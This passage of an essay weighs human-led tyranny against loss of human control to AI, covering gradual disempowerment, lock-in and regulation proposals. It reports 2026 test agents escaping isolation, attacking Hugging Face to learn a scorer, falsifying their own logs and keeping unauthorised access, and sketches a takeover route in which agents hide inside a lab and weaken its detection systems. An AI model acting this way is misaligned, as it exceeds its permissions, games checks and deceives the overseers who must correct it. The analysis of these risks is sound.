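Kapp had soldiers and the sympathy of many landowners, but no mass movement. Schneider writes that the republic's enemies learned from his failure, and from Hitler's failed putsch in Munich in 1923, that an open coup would not work. They turned to murder, street violence and the mass mobilisation that scholars treat as a mark of fascism. The Nazi party gave Hitler storm troopers, voters and eventually loyal officials, which solved much of the problem that had defeated Kapp.

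A ruler whose machines did this work could try Kapp's plan again. He might share the fascists' beliefs, but he would not need a mass party.

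## Whether losing human control is a different kind of danger

Harari worries less about a human ruler with an obedient automated army than about machines that stop obeying anyone. When he says fascism "is still human," he ranks every tyranny run by people as less dangerous than a world in which people no longer make the important decisions.

Much of the reasoning behind the remark is in what he told the London audience that evening, which The Nerve published. It runs roughly as follows:

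1. AI systems are agents, not tools, because they can make decisions by themselves.
2. No less intelligent being has ever controlled a more intelligent one.
3. If people build AI that is more intelligent than they are, power could pass out of human hands altogether.

Harari meant this as a warning. He said that people are still in control and could stay in control if they made the right decisions, though nobody knows how much time they have. He would keep using existing AI in medicine and transport, but he opposes the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

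### Decisions and control

Harari explained the first premise more fully in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*. He expects AI to start deciding which books to print and which cities to bomb, and eventually which new AIs to develop. He also gives everyday examples, such as software that decides who gets a loan, a job or a place at university.

A bank that uses lending software chose the program, set its goals and can replace it next month. Software can therefore make many decisions while people remain in control. The argument also requires that AI systems pursue goals their owners never asked for and that the owners can't stop them. Agents did pursue such goals in 2026, but their owners could still shut them down.

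Harari's examples also suggest that people could lose control of their society without any machine rebelling, if banks, employers, universities and armies each hand over decisions to AI for sensible reasons.

### What the chickens show

Harari's evidence for the second premise is that chickens don't control humans, and he expects the gap between AI and people to be at least as big. The comparison is weak because AI developers have forms of control that chickens never had over humans. To some extent, developers can design an AI, choose what to teach it, test it before release, read its notes and switch it off. However, an AI that understood the tests might learn to pass them dishonestly.

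The rule also has at least one exception. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who also fears losing control of AI, points out that a baby can make its far more intelligent mother get up in the night to feed it, because evolution gave mothers a strong desire to look after babies. If Hinton is right, control depends on the more intelligent being's goals as well as its intelligence, and developers have some influence over an AI's goals.

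Another difficulty comes from Harari's own observation, in the same interview, that experts in nuclear physics usually take their orders from experts in mythology or ideology. Soviet physicists worked for communist ideologues, and Iranian physicists work for theologians. The physicists may well be more intelligent, but millions of miners, engineers and farmers have to cooperate to build a bomb, and physics gives them no reason to do so.

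He has a good reply to this, because he thinks AI is mastering the same skill that the ideologues have. He said in London that humans conquered the world with language, and that something else can now use language better than they can. His premise would be more convincing as the claim that people might not be able to control something much better than they are at persuading and organising other people. The comparison with chickens provides very little evidence for that claim.

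People kill more than 70 billion chickens a year without hating them, because they want meat and the chickens can't stop them. An AI could likewise do people terrible harm without bearing them any ill will, if it had aims that conflicted with theirs and the power to carry them out.

### Two ways of losing control

Loss of human control means that AI systems, rather than any person or group, in effect decide what happens, and nobody can stop or correct them. It could happen in two quite different ways.

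One is a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own aims and seize power from the people who run them. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the most serious AI incident of 2026, describes a possible route. Agents might first establish themselves secretly on an AI company's computers. They could then recruit the company's newer and more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents would gain control of how it developed the next generation of AI. If governments and armies depended on those systems by then, the agents could take power by force.

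The other is gradual displacement, in which people lose their influence because nothing important depends on them any more. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this kind of loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents and no single defining event. Unlike a takeover, which would have a culprit and probably a date, gradual displacement might have neither.

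### How people could become unnecessary

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of gradual displacement. It offers two reasons why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, shopping and going on strike. The institutions also need people's work, so they tend to fail if they neglect people too badly. The second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

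In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and the share that goes to labour has stayed around 60% for more than a century. People mostly make things for other people. Competition could change this. Suppose one freight company lets AI choose its routes and suppliers, while a rival insists that a manager approve each decision. If the first company is faster and cheaper, the second has to copy it or close. Firms and students would also stop investing in skills that AI might soon have, so fewer people would be able to do the work and AI would become more necessary.

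The early stages might seem good. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task. People without shares or money from the state could then buy less, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. People might still live comfortably but have little influence over what the economy produces. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and households would struggle to afford necessities while output kept growing.

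Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a movement that destroyed its own followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas with each other could keep a harmful ideology going even without human followers. Many people might also prefer an AI's company because it can offer more patience and affection than most of us can get from other people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. These cultures have used modern tools to produce more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, but they have little influence over the states around them.

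Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that taxed AI companies, policed the streets with machines and used software to draft and interpret its laws would need far less from its citizens. It could still hold elections, but the winners might rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and interpret existing ones.

People might try to use one of these institutions to correct another. If wages collapsed, for example, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on the government for money, whereas the government now depends on their taxes. The companies could also spend part of their profits to influence the government and public opinion.

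Humans could lose control this way without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think making individual systems obedient would not be enough to prevent it. They also say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

Kulveit and colleagues rely heavily on the claim that institutions serve people because they need people's work. But democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work but still vote. Kulveit and colleagues also mention states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens, but Norway was a democracy for decades before it found oil and has remained one. Countries that already have strong democratic institutions when the money from AI arrives may likewise keep them. Norway isn't a complete test, though, because its government still depends on human police officers, soldiers and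 judges.

### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He objects that they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which is unlike most of history.

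People also respond to what they expect from a technology, sometimes long before it arrives. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. The belief that AI will take over could similarly set off mass protests, bans or a political crisis. Jedlička calls such a sudden break a "social singularity" and suggests that some of the most serious disruption could come from it, not only from the AI itself.

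This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. By September 2026 people inside the industry were already warning of the danger. Franzen (2026) lists some of these warnings in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. In one of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. That month, Anthropic's chief executive called for companies and countries to pace the development of the most advanced AI.

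But opposition can fail, as it did when English textile workers resisted the power loom. People resisting AI today would also face employers, governments and foreign rivals with reasons to keep adopting it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those reasons to get stronger as AI improves. Jedlička's criticism makes gradual displacement less certain and probably less gradual, but it doesn't show that people would keep control.

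### Tyrants and machines

Human-led tyranny means oppressive rule in which people make the decisions, whether or not they use AI. It differs from both kinds of loss of control in several ways.

| | Human-led tyranny | Takeover by AI | Gradual displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A ruler or a small group | AI systems with their own aims | No one in particular; many AI systems working for companies and states |
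| What do they want? | Usually power, wealth, glory or the victory of an ideology | Possibly something no person wants | Profit, growth or security, even when these no longer benefit people |
| Do they need people alive and working? | Yes, until machines can replace them | Only until machines can replace them | Less and less |
| Do they die, and does anyone succeed them? | They die, and a successor may change course | They have no natural lifespan, but newer systems may replace them | Institutions carry on, with newer systems replacing older ones |
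| Can people bargain with them or overthrow them? | Often | Perhaps at first, while the AI still needs people | Laws could reverse the process, but there is no ruler to overthrow |
| Whom can a court hold responsible? | The ruler and those who carried out the orders | The developers, if courts still have power | Hardly anyone, since each step may be lawful |

The most important difference is probably that every government so far has needed people. The Nazis murdered millions, but they also forced millions of foreigners to work on German farms and in German factories because the war economy could not run without them. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, though this need has never protected everyone.

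A ruler's aims are a less reliable limit. Human rulers need food and air, and most want someone to rule over, so few would choose a world without people. In March 1945, however, Hitler came close to seeking his own people's ruin when he ordered the destruction of the factories, bridges and power supplies that Germans would need to survive after the war. Many officials and commanders disobeyed, which largely prevented the destruction.

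Many dictatorships have ended or softened when the dictator died. Within a month of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed about a million prisoners. But a dictator's death doesn't reliably bring change, since the Kim family has ruled North Korea for three generations. AI systems don't age, but how much this matters depends on what would replace an old system. If each generation of AI trained the next to share its aims, people could not expect a milder successor.

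A human tyrant could also stop depending on people if machines could do the work of soldiers and officials. He would then be as hard to bargain with as an AI in most of these respects, though he would still grow old and a court might one day try him. The table's sharpest contrasts are based on tyrants up to now, and those contrasts could weaken as AI improves.

### States and companies as artificial agents

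David Runciman questions whether people have had the kind of control that Harari fears losing. In *The Handover* (2023), he argues that modern states and companies are already artificial agents. The idea goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who described the state in 1651 as an artificial man. People build and staff states and companies, but these can own property, sign contracts and start wars in their own name, and can outlive all their members. In 2015, for example, the British government paid off bonds that included debts from the 1720s.

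In Runciman's account, people handed much of their power to these artificial agents centuries ago and became far richer and safer as a result, but also became able to destroy themselves. Arms races and climate change show how badly this can go wrong. Most people in most countries would rather not live under the threat of nuclear war, for example, but states maintain the weapons anyway. On this view, AI would be a second handover, mostly to machines that states and companies own.

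This argument fits gradual displacement well, because companies and states would be doing the displacing, but it is less persuasive as a reason to think that nothing would change. A state may be an artificial agent, but it is made up of people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or vote for someone else. In Seoul in 2024, some of the people working for the state refused to carry out its order. If software replaced those people, the state would be artificial in a way that Hobbes's, which was made up of people, was not.

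In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy as another form of human government without a human ruler. She called it "rule by Nobody", a system of offices in which no person can be held responsible. She reasoned that if tyranny is government that doesn't have to account for itself, rule by Nobody is the most tyrannical form of all, because nobody is left to answer for its decisions. Someone already lives under something like this if their benefits stop and each official says another department made the decision.

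The Nazi state had a leader and an ideology, but it too relied on bureaucrats. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, claimed at his trial in 1961 that he had only followed orders. Arendt, who reported on the trial, rejected this excuse. She argued that a court judges a person, not a system, so a defendant who says he was a cog in the system still has to explain why he agreed to take part.

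That remedy works only when there are people in the system. Veitch argues that the law cannot restrain the decisions an AI agent makes for itself, since the agent isn't a legal person and isn't influenced by the threat of punishment. He calls the result a "global irresponsibility apparatus". He is right that fining a program would achieve nothing. But a court can still fine the company that released it or jail an executive who lied about its safety, as long as the company is within the court's reach. Everyone would escape responsibility only if lawmakers and courts let the owners blame the machine.

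### The people who own the machines

Several critics suspect that talk of AI as an independent agent already helps AI's owners do that. Hedges, like Lepore, focuses on the people behind the technology. Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about some people using it to oppress and kill others. The journalist's sentence "the AI denied her claim" leaves out the insurance company that bought the software and the manager who told it to save money.

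A company can also profit from describing its product as almost uncontrollable. A government that believes only a few firms can be trusted with such a powerful technology may protect them from competition. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, a commentary for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) says that Anthropic's warnings deserve to be taken seriously but should not become a cover for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

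These critics are right about who is responsible today, and ownership explains a lot, though not everything, about what AI systems do. A company can own a system, profit from it and still fail to control it, much as a mining company can own a dam that bursts. The owners' motives could contribute to such a failure, because a firm racing its competitors has less time to check what its AI agents are doing. Someone who thinks billionaires are the main danger therefore has a reason to worry about loss of control too.

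### What agents did in 2026

The best evidence that agents can act against their owners' wishes comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it.

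About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and in less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some agents coordinated the work of hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own task so that the group could learn something.

The agents had an oddly narrow purpose. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions because they wrongly thought the automatic scorer would check them. About 7% of the records METR examined contained small falsifications.

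The agents often knew they were breaking the rules. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one avoided deleting or restarting the company's systems because of "huge ethical risks" but kept using its unauthorised access. Only a handful considered telling OpenAI, and none did.

This is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents were unreliable, since they ignored the limits of their task, drew others in and hid some of what they did. It is much weaker evidence that they were seeking power, because they were trying to pass a test and, by METR's account, the attack wound down after many of their runs ended. A month earlier, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had similarly found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions, but outside artificial scenarios METR knew of none that had taken extreme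 actions to gain long-term power.

Cotra, one of the three investigators, still found the incident alarming. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months before, she thought it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She agrees that the agents were not pursuing a long-term plan or trying very hard to hide from people, but she worries that they might easily have done so if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automatic scorer. She also expects that within about six months, agents will be able to secretly establish themselves inside an AI company.

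Her 50% is only an impression, and the remaining steps could be much harder than the ones the agents managed. Agents that can get around a test may not know how to run an army or keep a power station working. But a system can seek power without wanting it for its own sake. If an agent will break into another company's computers for a better score, it might try to prevent its own shutdown for the same reason.

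The investigation also had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although those agents were often unreliable. The researchers did not examine a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. We can be fairly confident about what the agents under investigation did that week, but less confident about why they did it.

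### A warning from the Chinese Communist Party's journal

Harari warns that an autocrat could become the puppet of his own AI. That gives dictators, like democracies, a reason to fear losing control of AI instead of seeing it simply as a better tool.

China's government appears to take the danger seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers were describing. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the name Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). The essay says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ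 from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. A shorter version on the journal's website, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), repeated the warning word for word.

According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down.

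The warning is also only one sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan spends more space on the gap between rich and poor countries, the slow pace of international negotiations, and unnamed countries that restrict exports and form exclusive clubs. He or she says that loss of control threatens humanity and mentions no particular danger to the party. But Qing Yuan, like Harari, treats AI as something that might acquire goals of its own, which is a striking admission in the journal of a party that expects to control every important institution in the country. To make oversight faster, the essay proposes, among other things, speeding up work on trustworthy AI and on ways of identifying risks, so China would rely partly on AI to control AI.

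## Which danger is worse, and whether guarding against one invites the other

An AI takeover could kill everyone and leave nobody to rebuild, which is the main reason for thinking it worse than any human tyranny. The Khmer Rouge killed roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, but the survivors rebuilt the country.

Even if people survived, an AI with aims unrelated to human welfare might give their happiness no weight, whereas a dictator usually wants at least his family and followers to live well.

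But a takeover would not necessarily cause extinction. An AI that controlled the world's resources would give up very little by sparing people, so it might spare them even if it cared about them only slightly. A human tyrant could also destroy humanity, for instance by starting a war with engineered diseases. And some people would consider extinction less bad than a world in which a ruler tortured his enemies for centuries. Harari's ranking therefore depends on a moral judgment about suffering and death as well as on predictions.

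### Cruel people and indifferent machines

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, made the opposite case in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* in January 2025. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can monitor it much more closely than anyone monitors a child. He therefore expects the average AI to meet human moral standards better than the average person does.

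But Davidson accepts that the ranking could reverse, because the average person or AI wouldn't seize power. Suppose we could score how good someone's values are. People's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. AI systems average 60, but with a standard deviation of 25, because we know much less about what they will want. If only those who score below 30 seize power, the average human usurper scores about 26 and the average AI usurper about 18.

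Davidson doubts that the same threshold applies to every AI or person who seizes power. An AI might take over because its training failed to make it accept human control, even if that training gave it fairly decent aims. People who want to rule the world are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and some are sadistic or want revenge. An AI that cared only about some strange goal would have no reason to hurt anyone for pleasure.

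Davidson also gives reasons to doubt his conclusion. A ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals would have less to gain from mistreating people. Future AI systems may be trained mostly on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, and might then use the world's resources for things no person values. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to find out how a test was scored fit that worry better than they fit his description of early-2025 AIs as "really nice and ethical".

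The same essay, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, drew a reply from a reader who had discussed the question with other researchers. They had concluded that human takeover was probably better on average than AI takeover. Davidson's argument shows that cruelty is mainly a human danger, but it is less convincing about indifference, which can kill just as many people.

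### What experts expect

Even if one outcome is worse, the other may deserve more attention if it is much more likely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2024, reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in late 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, was 5%.

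Other respondents answered a narrower question, about such an outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so these figures are rough impressions. The broader question also doesn't fully separate the two dangers, since a permanent world dictatorship might count as a severe loss of power for humanity.

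In the same survey, 73% of researchers said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. They were rating how much concern the scenario deserved, not how likely it was, so the result doesn't show that they thought tyranny more likely than loss of control.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. "Superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Months of debate brought the two groups' estimates little closer. These estimates predate the AI agents of 2026, which have given people on both sides reasons to change them.

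### How a tyranny could become permanent

Lock-in means a political order becomes so secure that it could last for a very long time or forever. It would make either danger much worse, because future generations would have no chance to recover. No tyranny has achieved it so far.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked what could make totalitarian rule last longer. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, but the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened because later leaders lost faith in totalitarianism. Longer lifespans could delay the arrival of new leaders, and genetic screening or drugs could help a regime produce obedient citizens and loyal successors. Caplan most feared a world government. Without free countries for comparison, people might not realise how badly they lived, and the regime could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

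He estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall, and rose to 25% if only one country remained. These are one economist's guesses, but they show how much he thought the risk depended on whether rival states survived.

A constitution's text can survive for centuries, but new judges keep interpreting it according to new values. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, could store a detailed record of the values of an institution's founders and apply them to new situations itself. It could also keep many copies of the record and repair any that changed. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that it would probably be technically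 possible for such an institution to pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but does not predict that this will happen.

| How tyrannies have ended | Example | How technology might prevent it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | Spain after Franco, 1975 | Medicine extends his life, or AI keeps applying his aims | The AI misunderstands what he wanted |
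| Successors fight | The Soviet Union after Stalin, 1953 | An AI takes over without rivals | Factions control different AI systems |
| Foreign armies win | Nazi Germany, 1945 | One government rules the world | That government splits |
| People revolt | East Germany, 1989 | Machines watch and police everyone | The machines fail, or someone hacks them |

### Whether any order could be that secure

The dictatorships that Frantz and colleagues studied collapsed at a rate of 3.7% a year. At that rate, half would collapse within about 18 years. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would need a yearly risk of about 0.07%, roughly a fiftieth of that rate. For a million years, the yearly risk would have to be below one in a million.

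Digital copying can preserve information this reliably. If each copy of a ruler's instructions has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and less than one in a billion with 11. These figures apply only if the errors are independent. If all 11 copies contain the same design flaw, or one attacker can reach them all, the extra copies provide no protection.

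Politics produces many shared errors. A ruler may give contradictory instructions, or change his mind and find that his machines won't accept new ones. Competitors are an even bigger obstacle to lock-in, because a regime that rules only part of the world has to keep up with its rivals, which may force it to change. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, a writer who had argued that this century could shape the very distant future called lock-in one of the weakest parts of that argument and described the original treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

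A permanent human tyranny would also need AI that reliably kept its ruler's aims. If nobody can build such AI, a ruler who relies on AI is more likely to lose control of it than to rule through it forever. It is therefore very speculative that a regime could last for trillions of years. A regime that lasted 100 years is much easier to imagine, and the people who lived and died under it would not benefit from its eventual end.

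### How one danger could lead to the other

Plotters who used AI to seize power might struggle to keep control of the AI. They would have to work in secret, so they couldn't ask outside researchers to check their systems. They would also want AI that could deceive everyone else, and a model that can hide its loyalty to the plotters might also be able to hide other aims from them. If they later replaced their officials and soldiers with machines, they would have fewer people to help shut the machines down.

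Fear of losing control of AI could also lead to tyranny. After an AI disaster, a president might take over data centres, seize the best models and order surveillance of anyone able to build similar ones. Some of these steps could be justified, but emergency powers can outlast the emergency. The decree issued after the Reichstag fire remained in force until the end of Nazi rule.

A foreign rival's AI could provide a similar excuse. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. This fear is reasonable, since a dictatorship with much better AI might be able to dominate other countries. But a leader who wanted to avoid courts and elections could use the same fear to argue that the race left no time for them. Hurrying to win the race would also leave developers less time to make their AI safe.

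### Preventing disaster from the centre

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the conflict between remedies in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that destroys civilisation by default. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but if anyone could have made one at home from sand and a battery, a few angry people might have been enough to destroy the world's cities.

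Bostrom thought that surviving some black balls would require very effective preventive policing, stronger global governance or both. In his extreme example, everyone would have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would review the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He did not recommend building this system now, and he acknowledged that it could make tyranny worse. But if an ordinary computer could one day run a dangerous AI, similar reasoning would support watching everyone with a computer.

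The investor Peter Thiel considers such a remedy worse than the danger. In a June 2025 interview with *The New York Times*, he argued that a world tyrant, whom he called the Antichrist, would gain power by talking constantly about catastrophe and the need to stop it. A warning about surveillance is odd coming from a co-founder of Palantir, which sells governments software for combining their data, but that doesn't make it wrong. Caplan likewise estimates that a single world state would make permanent tyranny far more likely.

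Thiel's argument is much weaker because governments have options between doing nothing and forming a world state. They have limited nuclear weapons through treaties and inspections without merging into one state. Training the most advanced AI takes huge data centres, which inspectors can find without watching everyone at home. Such inspections would stop working if developers learned to train dangerous models on cheap equipment.

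Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier describe a path between these dangers in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They borrow the idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives in a narrow corridor where the state and society are both strong. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by letting the state watch and control everyone or by giving companies and private groups so much power that the state could no longer enforce its laws. People living under a weak state might then welcome a strongman, so one danger could lead to the other.

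### Spreading AI widely

If many companies and countries have powerful AI, no single one can easily dominate the rest. But each additional developer is another that might lose control of its AI, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These aims conflict because competitors won't keep to a shared limit unless they trust each other or someone can enforce it.

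In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they are less confident in restricting access. They call resilience the most neglected defence. A resilient society limits the damage when an AI system causes harm, for example by repairing vulnerable software quickly and making sure hospitals can work without their computers. These precautions don't require the government to watch anyone, and they would help against a foreign army's hackers as well as a runaway AI.

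How much resilience can achieve depends on how powerful AI becomes. Kapoor and colleagues believe that organisations and human habits will slow AI's effects, and they complain that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share the industry's assumption that superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. If that assumption is right, an AI might defeat every defence at once. Better defences would still be useful in the meantime, because the July attack relied on ordinary weaknesses in computer systems.

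### The November 2026 proposals

Amodei's essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law for the most advanced models. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) summarises its main elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
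- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much stronger model would have to wait before helping to build its successors.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

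The waiting period could help against both dangers. It would give evaluators time to find problems before a model influenced its successors, and make it harder for one company to use a small lead to pull far ahead of the others. But foreign developers would not have to wait unless their governments agreed.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies would shape regulation to suit themselves. He argued that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His objection is strongest if the law covers those models. Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, so a clear and high threshold would exempt most small firms. It could still hinder a new company trying to catch up with Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen also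 note that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

Other critics think Amodei trusts the companies too much. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei now says nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

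The power to block models is the part that could most easily help a tyrant. A president could use it to stop a critic's company from releasing models while approving those from a friendly company. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already warned against overly broad regulatory power. Such a process may not be enough, since months of litigation in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon left the company without a clear answer.

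Congress had passed none of this by early December. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the administration to veto whatever they passed.

### Measures that help against both

Outside testing is useful whether an AI has aims of its own or a secret loyalty to its maker's chief executive, because in both cases testers are looking for a hidden goal and can use many of the same methods. The testers need to be independent of both the company and the president. Amodei's list of risks to test for includes biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Secret loyalty might come under the "other key national security risks" he mentions, but it would be safer to name it.

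Published rules for models help because outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with them. If a company promises that its models won't help anyone seize power, an employee who finds a secret exception has clear evidence of wrongdoing. The same rules can also prohibit a model from resisting correction or shutdown. Testers would still have to check that the model follows the rules, since publishing them doesn't guarantee it.

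Dividing authority over powerful systems would prevent any one person from removing their safeguards or turning them against the public. It would also give more people a chance to notice a malfunction. But it would slow decisions, and the delay could be serious during an attack, so the rules might let any one of several authorities shut a system down but require all of them to agree before expanding its powers.

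LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes something similar for the American government. Congress would have a say over major government AI systems, much as the Senate does over senior appointments. This would replace some of the restraint that human soldiers and officials now provide, but only if members of Congress were willing to refuse a president of their own party. The recent fall in V-Dem's score for Congress gives reason to doubt that they would be.
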